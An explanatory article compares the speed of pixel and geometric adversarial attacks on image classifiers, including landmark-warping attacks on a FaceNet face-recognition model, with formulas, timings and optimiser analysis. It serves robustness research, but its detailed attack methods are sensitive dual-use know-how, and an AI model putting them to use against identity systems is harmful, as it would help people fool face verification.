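# Why geometric adversarial attacks have been slower than pixel attacks, and what their speed means for identity systems

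## What are pixel attacks and geometric attacks, and how is their speed measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, while a person sees little or no difference. For images, there are two broad kinds of attack. A pixel attack changes the image's brightness and colour values but leaves its content in place. A geometric attack changes where the content appears by rotating, shifting or bending the image. Pixel attacks can succeed after one or a few steps of computation, whereas early geometric attacks could take tens of seconds per image.

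*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives two reasons why an attack's running time matters. Slowness could stop a real attacker from using the method, and it also matters for adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs that they generate during training. Adversarial training needs much faster attacks, because a developer has to generate a new one for every training image many times over, while someone who wants to fool a system once can wait several minutes for an image.

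### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier assigns a label to an image. It takes in the image as a list of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible label. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier returns the label with the highest probability. A loss function measures how bad the prediction is. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, is close to zero when the correct label has a probability near one, and it grows as that probability falls. Developers train a classifier by adjusting its internal weights to reduce the loss. An attacker tries to increase the loss by changing the image, without changing the weights.

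To do so, the attacker needs the gradient, a list with one entry for each number in the image, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. Computing it takes a forward pass through the model, from image to loss, and a backward pass, from the loss back to the image. Together, the two passes make one gradient evaluation, which produces every entry at once. Inception v3, a widely used network, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, so a single evaluation produces 268,203 entries.

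Only a white-box attacker, who knows the model in full, can compute this gradient directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Carlini and Wagner point out that a black-box attacker can train a substitute model, attack it and submit the results to the real target, since adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. In their own work they assume white-box access, as the conservative assumption when judging a defence.

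### Pixel attacks

The cheapest gradient attack uses one evaluation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and L the loss. The budget ε is a fixed limit on how much any pixel value may change. Taking the sign keeps the direction of each slope but discards its size, so every pixel value with a non-zero slope moves up or down by exactly ε.

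The formula is based on reasoning about a linear model with n weights of average size m. If the attacker moves each input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output changes by ε·m·n. Each pixel changes by only ε, but the effect on the output grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.25, FGSM caused a neural network to misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test set. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ε at 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%.

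Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same step, repeated at a smaller size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Π stands for projection back into the budget, which moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to that limit after each step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered closely, and in separate runs the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. They conjectured that no other first-order method, one that uses only the gradient at the current point, would find much better solutions. Their experiments used pixel budgets, so the conjecture doesn't directly apply to warps. It has held up well for pixel attacks, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD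 as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

The Carlini-Wagner attack is slower than FGSM because it looks for the smallest change δ that produces the attacker's chosen label. It does this by minimising ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where f is zero or negative once the attack succeeds and c sets the balance between the two terms. In their evaluation, Carlini and Wagner searched over c in 20 rounds of 10,000 optimiser steps each, for a total of 200,000 gradient evaluations, while FGSM needs one.

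Part of that difference arises because PGD looks for an error within a given budget, while Carlini-Wagner looks for the smallest change that causes one. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, note that a tester has to restart PGD for each budget, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needs a full optimisation for each value of c. A comparison at one budget therefore favours PGD, because it leaves out the restarts.

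### Geometric attacks

The most general way to describe a warp is a flow field, a list of displacement vectors, one per pixel. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, built their attack on it. Each vector (Δu, Δv) starts at a pixel of the altered image and points to the place in the original from which that pixel takes its value. The place (u, v) will usually fall between pixels, so the attack takes a weighted average of the four nearest, a method known as bilinear sampling:

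x_adv(i) = Σ_q x(q) · (1 − |u − u_q|) · (1 − |v − v_q|)

The sum runs over the four neighbouring pixels q, with positions (u_q, v_q). If the vector points a quarter of the way from a dark pixel of value 0.2 to a bright one of value 1.0 on its right, the result is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.40. A tenth of a pixel further to the right, it would be 0.48. The output changes smoothly with the displacement, at a rate equal to the difference between the two neighbours' values, so an attacker can extend the gradient calculation from the pixel values to the displacements.

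*Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) introduced the device so that networks could learn to straighten their own inputs. The paper gives the derivatives and reports that the sampling adds very little time. One gradient evaluation for a warp should therefore take about as long as one for a pixel attack on the same model, so any large difference in speed more likely comes from the number of evaluations or from work done outside the model.

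Bilinear sampling gives attackers limited gradients because it uses only the four nearest pixels. In a flat patch of colour the gradient is zero, so the attacker learns nothing about pixels further away. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) calls the method inherently unreliable. The effect is visible in the attack from *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018), which applies small deformations repeatedly. Its displacements concentrate along the edges in the picture, where neighbouring pixels differ most.

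The size of a geometric attack is also better measured by how far pixels move than by how much their values change. Xiao and colleagues give the example of an image shifted by one pixel, which looks the same to a person. If the image contains a vertical black line one pixel wide on a white background, a sideways shift turns every pixel of the old line white and every pixel of the new one black, the largest possible change in value. In Alaifari and colleagues' successful attacks on Inception v3, the largest displacement in an image averaged 0.60 of a pixel, while the largest change in a pixel value averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. That change is about 26 times a common limit on pixel changes for such images, 2/255 or about 0.008, so a rule written for pixel attacks would exclude these warps as gross distortions.

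Researchers therefore limit the movement. Alaifari and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if no pixel moved more than three pixels, whereas Xiao and colleagues set no fixed limit and added a penalty to the attack's objective for neighbouring pixels that move differently. Neither rule directly measures what a person notices or converts into a pixel budget. This complicates speed comparisons between the two families, because there is no agreed setting at which a pixel attack and a warp are equally noticeable. Image-quality scores do not solve the problem, because different scores can rank the same attack differently. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared its warping attack on radar images of vehicles with eight other methods. The warping attack came fifth of the nine on a score computed from pixel differences, but first on two scores designed to track structure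 and perceived similarity.

Warps differ greatly in how many numbers the attacker has to choose.

| Kind of geometric attack | What the attacker chooses | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift of the whole image | One angle and two distances | 3 |
| Movement of facial landmarks | Two distances for each of 68 points | 136 |
| Dense flow field on a 299 × 299 image | Two distances for each of 89,401 pixels | 178,802 |

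A landmark is a located point on a face, such as the corner of an eye, and a common detector returns 68 of them. The attacker moves these points, and a smooth interpolation, such as a thin-plate spline, moves the rest of the image with them. Other warps have an intermediate number of variables. An affine warp, which adds scaling and skewing to rotation and shift, has six, and a change of perspective has eight. The radar attack by Zhang and colleagues moves nine control points, for 18 variables, and they found no further benefit from a finer grid. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports a similar result for attacks that use warps only to vary the image while computing gradients on a substitute model. The eight-variable perspective change did better than affine warps, thin-plate splines and dense elastic deformation.

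An attacker can try a grid of combinations without a gradient when there are three variables, but not when there are 178,802. The number of variables does not by itself explain why geometric attacks are slow, however, since a pixel attack on the same colour image has 268,203 variables and FGSM handles all of them in one evaluation.

### Four measures of speed

Attackers and testers experience speed as running time in seconds, which is the hardest measure to compare. Carlini and Wagner declined to publish exact times because they thought an unfair comparison was worse than none. They had written only one of their attacks to process hundreds of images at once on a graphics processor, which made it 10 to 100 times faster. They did report that no attack took more than a few minutes on any image.

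*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) later compared 102 attack implementations under common conditions, and its results show that running time can vary widely even when the number of passes through a model barely changes. One pixel attack made about 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes against each of five CIFAR-10 models, but took 3.4 seconds on the fastest model and 278.8 on the slowest. Batching, or processing many images together, also affects running time. PGD from one software library and a near-identical attack from another made almost the same number of passes, yet took 282 and 692 seconds with batches of 128 images. With one image at a time, they took 10.0 and 10.2 seconds. The difference in the batched times came from how the software handled batches, not from the attacks themselves.

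An attack's settings can affect its running time more than any other factor. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) timed pixel attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a single graphics processor. DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest boundary between labels and stops once it has crossed, finished in under a minute. A computationally heavy version of PGD took about 18 hours and a heavy version of Carlini-Wagner took 55 hours, or roughly 130 and 400 seconds an image. Pixel attacks are therefore not always fast, and the speed ratio between any two attacks depends on the settings of both. This includes the published claim that one geometric attack is about 200 times faster than another.

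Counting iterations, the steps of the optimiser, makes the comparison independent of hardware, but some iterations take more computation than others. Zhang and colleagues, for example, average the gradients of several warped copies before each step. Alaifari and colleagues report an average of 7.0 iterations on one MNIST model and 4.1 on Inception v3, but each iteration computed gradients for all nine wrong labels on MNIST and for only one on Inception v3. The attack therefore needed about 63 gradients on MNIST and about 4 on Inception v3.

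Gradient evaluations are a better unit for white-box attacks, and Cinà and colleagues used a version of it, allowing each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total. Counting passes reveals differences between implementations of the same attack. Two libraries' versions of DeepFool made 255 and 1,341 backward passes on average, and the one that made more succeeded less often. The count still leaves out the size of the model and any computation outside it, such as fitting a spline. The computation needed for each evaluation can also vary. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) estimated that PGD with 20 to 100 steps takes roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying an image once. They then showed that much of the computation inside the network barely changes from one step to the next, and by reusing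 it they matched ordinary adversarial training with 30% of the usual computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which deals with attacks on language models, counts arithmetic operations instead, because hardware and batching can change elapsed time by orders of magnitude.

The stopping rule affects all of these counts. An attack that stops at the first wrong answer will look faster than one that goes on to shrink the change or raise the model's confidence in the error, even if both reach the first error at the same step. Averages can also leave out failures. The iteration counts from Alaifari and colleagues cover only the images on which the attack succeeded. That matters little at success rates near 99%, as theirs were, but a weak attack that fails on hard images could look very fast.

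The main constraint on a black-box attacker is the number of queries, where a query is one input submitted to a system whose output the attacker can see. The system's owner can limit queries or charge for them, whatever hardware the attacker has. Papers use "query" in different ways, so their figures are easy to confuse. Cinà and colleagues count every forward or backward pass as a query. For attacks prepared on a substitute model, *BlackboxBench* (2023) uses "query budget" to mean the number of iterations on the substitute, none of which involve the target. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, records forward passes, elapsed time and arithmetic operations, and separates the resources needed to find an attack from those needed to use it. This distinction is also useful for images, because an attacker may run computations on a substitute model for hours and then submit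 a single image to the target.

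## How large was the speed gap, and what was timed?

The claim that one geometric attack is about 200 times faster than another comes from a single experiment. In *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces*, Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2018) timed three geometric attacks on a computer with a 3.3 GHz processor and one NVIDIA TITAN X graphics card. stAdv, the dense-warp attack by Xiao and colleagues, took 27.177 seconds per face on average. Fast landmark manipulation (FLM), which moves facial landmarks, took 0.126 seconds. A grouped version (GFLM), which shifts and resizes whole features such as the nose or mouth, took 0.254 seconds. FLM was about 216 times as fast as stAdv, and GFLM about 107 times. All three succeeded on more than 99% of faces, so a lower success rate doesn't explain the faster times.

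The target was a version of FaceNet, a widely used face-recognition network, which Dabouei and colleagues had trained to name the person in a photo. The training set, CASIA-WebFace, has more than 494,000 photos of 10,575 people, and the attacked faces came from the same set. Dabouei and colleagues don't say how many faces they timed. On one such machine, FLM would have needed about 17 hours to attack the full set. stAdv, at 27 seconds per face, would have needed about 155 days, so its average probably comes from a much smaller sample.

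### Number of steps and time per step

An attack can be slow because it takes many iterations or because each iteration takes a long time. Dabouei and colleagues published average times and average iteration counts for the landmark attacks. Dividing the average time by the average iteration count gives the time per iteration, here and below. FLM needed an average of 2.8 iterations at 45 milliseconds each, and GFLM needed 5.2 at 49 milliseconds each. The researchers also ran both attacks on one region of the face at a time, which gives ten more pairs of figures to check against.

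| Landmarks moved | FLM iterations | FLM seconds | FLM ms per iteration | GFLM iterations | GFLM seconds | GFLM ms per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.8 | 0.126 | 45 | 5.2 | 0.254 | 49 |
| Eyebrows | 9.6 | 0.473 | 49 | 21.1 | 1.019 | 48 |
| Eyes | 11.5 | 0.511 | 44 | 18.6 | 0.781 | 42 |
| Nose | 8.8 | 0.495 | 56 | 10.7 | 0.575 | 54 |
| Mouth | 10.4 | 0.455 | 44 | 20.2 | 0.868 | 43 |
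| Jaw | 8.7 | 0.420 | 48 | 37.6 | 1.804 | 48 |

The time per iteration stayed between 42 and 56 milliseconds, although the number of iterations varied by a factor of 13. GFLM took seven times as long when it could move only the jaw as when it could move the whole face, because it needed seven times as many iterations.

The paper gives no iteration count for stAdv, so converting its 27.177 seconds into steps requires assuming a time per step. At 45 to 49 milliseconds per landmark iteration, that time is equivalent to roughly 550 to 600 iterations, or 480 to 650 using the full range in the table. This is an inference, but if it is right, nearly all of the gap came from the number of steps, and computing a dense warp was not itself slow. That would fit the earlier finding by Jaderberg and colleagues that bilinear sampling adds very little time to a pass through a network.

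The assumption could be wrong in either direction. Every landmark iteration includes fitting a thin-plate spline, which stAdv doesn't need, so a step of stAdv might be faster and the true number of steps higher. But stAdv uses L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the loss's curvature from earlier gradients. Some implementations run it on the main processor while the network runs on the graphics card, and moving data between the two adds time to each step. Still, for the time per step to be a larger factor than the number of steps, stAdv would have had to finish in about 40 evaluations, each taking some two-thirds of a second, nearly 15 times as long as a landmark iteration.

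The landmark times also include almost no time for one-off work. GFLM's time rises by 48 milliseconds per extra iteration between 5.2 and 37.6 iterations, and extending that line back to zero iterations leaves only about 5 milliseconds. But a landmark attack must first find the 68 landmarks with a separate detector, so either detection took a few milliseconds or Dabouei and colleagues left it out of the timing. If detection had taken 100 milliseconds and they had counted it, FLM's speed advantage over stAdv would have fallen from 216 times to about 120.

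Fixed overhead like this matters most for short attacks. *CosPGD* (2023) gives times for PGD on a network that estimates motion in driving scenes, and those times include loading the data and saving the results. Three steps took 5.90 minutes and 40 steps took 37.45, so each extra step added about 0.85 minutes. Overhead therefore made up more than half of the three-step attack's time, and the 40-step attack took only 6.3 times as long even though it had 13 times as many steps.

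### When each attack stops

The three attacks also had different goals. FLM moves the prediction away from the correct identity and succeeds with any wrong one. stAdv, as Xiao and colleagues designed it, searches for a smooth warp that produces one chosen wrong label. Reaching a chosen label can be much harder when there are 10,575 of them. Dabouei and colleagues don't state whether they ran stAdv with a chosen label or adapted it to accept any error.

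The search for a smooth warp can continue long after the label has changed. The objective has two terms:

L_adv(x, f) + τ · L_flow(f)

Here f is the flow field. L_adv measures how far the chosen label's logit is below the highest of the others, L_flow penalises neighbouring pixels that move differently, and τ is the weight of that penalty. Xiao and colleagues used a τ of 0.05 throughout and required no safety margin, so L_adv stops falling as soon as the chosen label has the highest logit. From then on, the optimiser can improve the objective only by making the warp smoother. FLM also penalises large landmark movements, but its spline produces a smooth warp without a search.

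A public implementation of stAdv by Dumont (2018) shows how long this second phase could last. It passes the problem to an L-BFGS routine from SciPy, a scientific software library, and never checks whether the label has changed. The routine runs until the relative improvement in the loss falls to about two parts in 10¹⁵, unless it reaches another limit first. That threshold is a million times stricter than SciPy's default. According to the documentation for the package, stadv, users can change the stopping condition, so two people could run the same attack on the same image and report very different times.

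Dumont's demonstration also shows why iterations are a poor measure of how much computation this optimiser does. It made the model classify a handwritten 0 as a 2 in 8 iterations, but these took 73 evaluations of the loss and its gradient, because L-BFGS tries several step lengths before it accepts one. If stAdv had needed the same 73 evaluations on a face, each would have taken about 370 milliseconds, eight times as long as a landmark iteration. The gap of 216 would then combine a factor of 26 from the number of evaluations and a factor of 8 from the time for each. The demonstration attacked one image of 28 × 28 pixels on a small network, so its count can't be applied to faces, but it shows that the estimate of 550 to 600 steps could be several times too high.

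The implementation and stopping rule behind the 27 seconds are unclear. Dabouei and colleagues released their code as *FLM*, with instructions for FLM and GFLM but not stAdv. The user supplies one image, its label and a step size, and there is no setting for the number of iterations. The average of 2.8 iterations means the count varied from face to face, which suggests FLM stops once the model misidentifies the face, though the instructions don't confirm it.

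If stAdv did continue past the first error, the extra time didn't make its errors more decisive than those of the other attacks. At the end of the attack, the model gave the correct identity an average probability of 0.0166 under stAdv, 0.0120 under GFLM and 0.0072 under FLM. Any benefit would have been a smoother warp, but Dabouei and colleagues didn't measure smoothness. They also didn't record when stAdv first changed the label, so we can't tell how much of the 27 seconds was spent fooling the model and how much was spent improving the warp afterwards.

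### What the experiment left out

Dabouei and colleagues describe FLM as about 200 times faster than "the previous geometric attacks", but stAdv is the only one they timed. The deformation attack by Alaifari and colleagues, which had appeared earlier the same year, needed only a few iterations per image and would have been much closer to FLM in speed.

They timed no pixel attacks, and for FGSM they report only success rates in a test of defences. The factor of 200 therefore compares two geometric attacks, not geometric attacks with pixel attacks. The landmark figures allow a rough estimate of that second gap. Each FLM iteration contains one gradient evaluation plus the spline work, so FGSM should have taken no more than about 45 milliseconds on the same machine. By that estimate, stAdv was at least 600 times slower than the fastest pixel attack, and FLM was about three times slower. PGD with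 ten steps would have taken up to half a second, possibly longer than either landmark attack.

### Slow pixel attacks

FGSM is the most favourable pixel attack for such a comparison. Matyasko and Chau timed a range of pixel attacks on 1,000 images from Restricted ImageNet, a version of the ImageNet photo collection with fewer and broader labels. They used a Titan V, a newer card than the TITAN X. DeepFool took 173 seconds for the whole set, or about 0.17 seconds an image, and Carlini-Wagner took 36,451 seconds, or about 36 seconds an image. Carlini-Wagner was slower per image than stAdv was per face. It took 211 times as long as DeepFool, which is almost the same as the ratio between stAdv and FLM.

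The cause is also similar. DeepFool stops at the first error, while Matyasko and Chau ran Carlini-Wagner for nine rounds of 1,000 steps and turned off early stopping, so it kept searching for a smaller change. On CIFAR-10, where they allowed 10,000 steps per round, the ratio was nearly 1,200. Searching for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of accepting any error, can therefore create a gap of two or three orders of magnitude even between two pixel attacks.

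The first attack on deep networks, which Szegedy and colleagues published in 2013, also used L-BFGS, but to change pixel values. Matyasko and Chau call that attack impractical against large models because L-BFGS is computationally intensive and the attack has to repeat the whole optimisation for each weight it gives to the size of the change. stAdv with a fixed τ avoids this repetition but still uses L-BFGS.

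PGD can also be slow because it is restarted many times. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* describes a version that took about 18 hours on 500 CIFAR-10 images. It started from 10,000 random points for each image and took 40 steps from each, or 400,000 gradient evaluations per image. Dividing the 18 hours by 10,000 suggests that a single start would have taken about 6.5 seconds for all 500 images.

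The extra starts were sometimes worth the time. On the CIFAR-10 model used for the timing, at one of the tested budgets, they lowered the share of images still classified correctly only from 44.0% to 42.2%. On an adversarially trained MNIST model, they lowered it from 75.8% to 24.8%, so a tester who relied on one start would have badly overestimated that model's robustness. An attacker who needs one error from an undefended model has little use for 10,000 starts.

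Attacks limited to changing a few pixels are also slow, because the attacker has to choose which pixels to change as well as how to change them. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) timed several of these attacks on 1,000 images. The fastest took 42 minutes (2.5 seconds per image), and the slowest, a version of PGD called PGD₀, took 750 minutes (45 seconds per image).

### Recent timings

Some pixel attacks remain slow despite faster hardware. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) timed DiffPGD, which uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to keep its results looking natural. Fifty iterations on a 256 × 256 image took about 23 seconds, close to stAdv's time for a face in 2018. The number of steps is modest, but each takes about 460 milliseconds. The paper's own method, ScorePGD, runs 50 iterations in about 2 seconds. On 512 × 512 images, DiffPGD takes about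 50 seconds and ScorePGD about 3.

Even two attacks with the same number of steps can differ widely in running time. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) ran several pixel attacks for ten steps each on an NVIDIA A30 card, in batches of 50 images. PGD took 21.3 seconds and NCS took 288.4, over 13 times as long. But NCS examples worked much better on models that the attack hadn't used. Of the examples prepared on one network and tested on Inception v3, 62.8% of those from NCS succeeded, compared with 20.5% of those from PGD. If the times cover the full test set of 1,000 images, which Tao and colleagues don't specify, PGD took about 21 milliseconds an image and NCS about 290.

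The table below lists the main timings in order. Each is a total time divided by the number of images, except those from Dabouei and colleagues and those for DiffPGD and ScorePGD.

| Attack | Kind | Target and setting | Seconds per image | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Pixel | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | Matyasko and Chau |
| FLM | Geometric | Faces | 0.126 | Dabouei and colleagues |
| DeepFool | Pixel | Restricted ImageNet | 0.17 | Matyasko and Chau |
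| GFLM | Geometric | Faces | 0.254 | Dabouei and colleagues |
| ScorePGD | Pixel | 256 × 256 images, 50 iterations | 2 | *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* |
| Carlini-Wagner | Pixel | CIFAR-10, 9 rounds of 10,000 steps | 15 | Matyasko and Chau |
| DiffPGD | Pixel | 256 × 256 images, 50 iterations | 23 | *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* |
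| stAdv | Geometric | Faces | 27 | Dabouei and colleagues |
| Carlini-Wagner | Pixel | Restricted ImageNet, 9 rounds of 1,000 steps | 36 | Matyasko and Chau |
| PGD₀ | Pixel | Few pixels changed | 45 | *Sparse-PGD* |
| PGD | Pixel | CIFAR-10, 10,000 starts | 130 | *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* |

None of these experiments timed a pixel attack and a geometric attack on the same machine, and they used different networks, image sizes and batch sizes. Small differences in the table therefore aren't meaningful, and the order of stAdv, DiffPGD and Carlini-Wagner could easily change in a controlled test. The variation in speed within each kind of attack is harder to attribute to equipment. Matyasko and Chau measured a 211-fold speed difference between two pixel attacks on one card, and Dabouei and colleagues measured a 216-fold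 difference between two geometric attacks on another.

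## Why was warping a whole image so expensive to optimise?

stAdv needed about 27 seconds per face, probably because it made many passes through the network and not because any one pass was slow. Part of the explanation is the objective that Xiao and colleagues chose and the solver they ran on it. The rest comes from the warp itself, whose gradients carry less information than those of a pixel attack.

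### What stAdv minimises

stAdv adjusts a flow field f to reduce L_adv + τ · L_flow. In full, with t as the attacker's chosen label, the first term is:

L_adv = max( max_{i≠t} g(x_adv)_i − g(x_adv)_t , κ )

Here g(x_adv)_i is the logit for label i on the warped image. If the highest logit is 9, for "cat", and the chosen label "dog" has a logit of 4, L_adv is 5. The constant κ, which Xiao and colleagues set to 0, is the lowest value L_adv can take.

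The second term, the smoothness penalty, is:

L_flow = Σ_p Σ_{q∈N(p)} √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² )

The sum adds up the differences in displacement between each pixel p and each of its neighbours q. It is the total variation of the flow, a measure researchers had earlier used to remove noise from pictures.

The penalty depends only on differences between how neighbouring pixels move, so sliding the whole image by three pixels adds nothing. Suppose an attack moves 100 pixels by half a pixel each in the same direction, and every pixel has four neighbours. If the 100 pixels are scattered, each one differs from all four neighbours. The sum counts every pair twice, so the penalty is 400. Multiplying by a τ of 0.05 gives 20, on the same scale as the logits. If the pixels form a 10 × 10 block, only the 40 pairs along its border differ, and the weighted penalty is 2. The warps with the lowest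 penalties therefore move neighbouring pixels together.

The weight τ controls how much the optimisation favours a smooth warp over fooling the model. If τ is too high, the minimum can be a warp that doesn't change the label, and the attack fails. If it is too low, the warp may be rougher than necessary. Xiao and colleagues fixed τ at 0.05 for their main experiments. For the appendix examples, they searched between 0.0005 and 0.05 for a value that fooled the model with the least deformation, which meant repeating the whole optimisation for every value they tried.

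### How L-BFGS works

Xiao and colleagues minimised the objective using L-BFGS with a backtracking line search. L-BFGS estimates the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes, to set how far it moves in each direction.

For a flow field on a 299 × 299 image, a full table of curvatures would have 178,802 rows and as many columns, or about 32 billion entries. Storing it in single precision would take 128 gigabytes. L-BFGS avoids building the table by keeping a short history of its recent steps and the resulting changes in the gradient, which it uses to work out the next direction. A history of ten steps takes up about 3.6 million numbers, or 14 megabytes. stAdv's solver computes only gradients and infers the curvature from them, although Alaifari and colleagues call it second order.

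The result is a direction d, which may be good for only a short distance. The line search decides how far to go. It usually starts with a full step, α = 1, and accepts it only if the objective F falls by enough:

F(f + αd) ≤ F(f) + c · α · (∇F · d)

The constant c is small, often 0.0001, and ∇F · d is negative because d points downhill. If the test fails, the algorithm reduces α, for example by half, and tries again. Each trial warps the image again and runs it through the network, and many implementations also compute a new gradient. These repeated trials are why Dumont's demonstration of stAdv needed about nine evaluations per iteration. PGD has no such test and takes one step per gradient evaluation.

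L-BFGS often needs far fewer iterations than plain gradient descent when the objective is smooth, but stAdv's objective has corners. L_adv has one where the chosen label's score equals the highest score among the other labels. The square root in L_flow has one wherever two neighbouring pixels move identically, which is everywhere if the search starts from an unwarped image. Bilinear sampling adds another each time a displacement crosses from one pair of pixels to the next. The gradient jumps at a corner, so a curvature estimate from earlier steps can be badly wrong, and the line search may have to reject several steps. It is hard to judge how much this slowed stAdv, because Xiao and colleagues don't report the number of evaluations.

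### What the search achieved

stAdv almost always worked on undefended models. Aiming for a chosen wrong label, it succeeded on 99.95%, 99.98% and 100% of images with three MNIST networks, and on 99.56% and 98.84% with two CIFAR-10 networks. Xiao and colleagues showed examples on ImageNet photographs but gave no success rate for them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *SSTA*, later measured 100% on each of five ImageNet networks, including two of the newer transformer type.

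The penalty was meant to make the warps hard to see, and Xiao and colleagues tested whether it did. They made 600 warped photographs and showed each one beside its original for two seconds. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then had unlimited time to pick the more realistic image. In 2,740 answers from 93 people, the warped image won 47.01% of the time, with a margin of 1.96 percentage points. If people couldn't tell the two apart, the figure would be 50%. The published margin is probably a 95% margin for sampling error, which would be about 1.9 points for that many answers. That would mean people were slightly better than chance at spotting the original.

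Liu and colleagues got a very different result with a stricter test. They gave more than 20 participants up to 100 seconds per image, let them zoom in, and asked whether the image was the same as a clean one beside it. Participants spotted more than 90% of stAdv's images. The two findings are compatible, since a person can see that two pictures differ without knowing which is the original. Liu and colleagues were also promoting a rival attack and don't state which τ they used for stAdv, so their version may have been rougher than the one in the earlier study. Still, the evidence that stAdv's warps are invisible comes from two-second glances, and the long optimisation didn't guarantee that people would miss the changes when comparing an image closely with the original.

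### Why a pixel budget has an exact answer

FGSM is fast because it solves a simplified problem exactly. It treats the loss as linear in the pixel values, so a small change δ raises the loss by Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i. Each pixel value's limit is independent of the others, so the attacker can push each one separately as far as the budget allows.

If three pixel values have gradients of 3, −1 and 0.2, and each can change by at most 0.1, the best changes are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1. They raise the estimated loss by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.42. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes this as a closed-form solution "for the cost of one call to back-propagation", meaning one backward pass. PGD repeats the step because the real loss isn't linear, but each repetition can be solved exactly in the same way.

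stAdv's smoothness penalty removes this shortcut. The best displacement for one pixel now depends on the displacements of its neighbours, theirs depend on their own neighbours, and so on across the image. The attacker can't solve for each pixel separately.

The straight-line approximation of the loss is also not much use. The penalty for sliding the whole image is zero, so if the loss really were a straight line, the attack with the lowest penalty would usually be to slide the image until the label changed. If each pixel of movement narrowed a 5-logit gap by 0.1 logits, the image would have to slide 50 pixels. But the gradient at the starting point is almost useless for predicting the loss 50 pixels away, so the solver has to move in short steps and measure the gradient again after each one.

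*Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) similarly attributes stAdv's need for "more expensive solvers" to the smoothness penalty. Its own attack limits the length of each displacement instead, which makes the pixels independent again, so each step has an exact solution.

But smooth warps don't always require a long search. Alaifari and colleagues compute a displacement for every pixel directly from the gradient, then smooth the whole field with a Gaussian filter, the same operation that blurs a photograph. The filter needs no extra pass through the network. stAdv is slow because it searches for the best trade-off between total variation and the model's error, which is harder than finding some smooth warp that works.

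### Why a warp's gradient is less useful

A pixel attack can change a pixel to any value within its budget. A warp can only bring in values from elsewhere in the picture, so its effect depends on what lies nearby. Alaifari and colleagues derive the consequence from the chain rule. For a greyscale image, and leaving out a constant for the image's scale, it is:

∂L/∂f_p = ∂L/∂x_p × (slope of the image at p)

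The gradient for a warp is the gradient a pixel attack would use, multiplied by the rate at which brightness changes from one pixel to the next. For a colour image, the attacker adds up this product over the three colour channels. Brightness doesn't change within a flat patch, so the warp's gradient is zero there, however sensitive the model is to those pixels.

A row of four pixels with intensities 0, 0, 1, 1 has one edge, between the second and third pixels. Each output pixel can take its value from a point closer to the middle of the row. The table compares the values predicted from the slope at the starting point with the values bilinear sampling gives.

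| Pixel | Starting value | Slope towards the middle | Predicted after 0.5 pixel | Actual | Predicted after 1.5 pixels | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

All four predictions are correct for a displacement of half a pixel but wrong for one and a half pixels. The slopes at pixels 1 and 4 are zero, so the attacker can't tell from them that a displacement of slightly more than one pixel would start to change those pixels' values. At pixels 2 and 3, the predicted value goes outside the picture's range of intensities, while the real value stops changing once the displacement crosses the edge.

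Pixels 2 and 3 also have a different slope on each side. Moving pixel 2 right raises its value, but moving it left doesn't change it. At zero displacement, software has to pick one side. A program that always uses the neighbour on the right would compute a slope of 1 at pixel 2 and 0 at pixel 3, so its first step would miss half of the edge.

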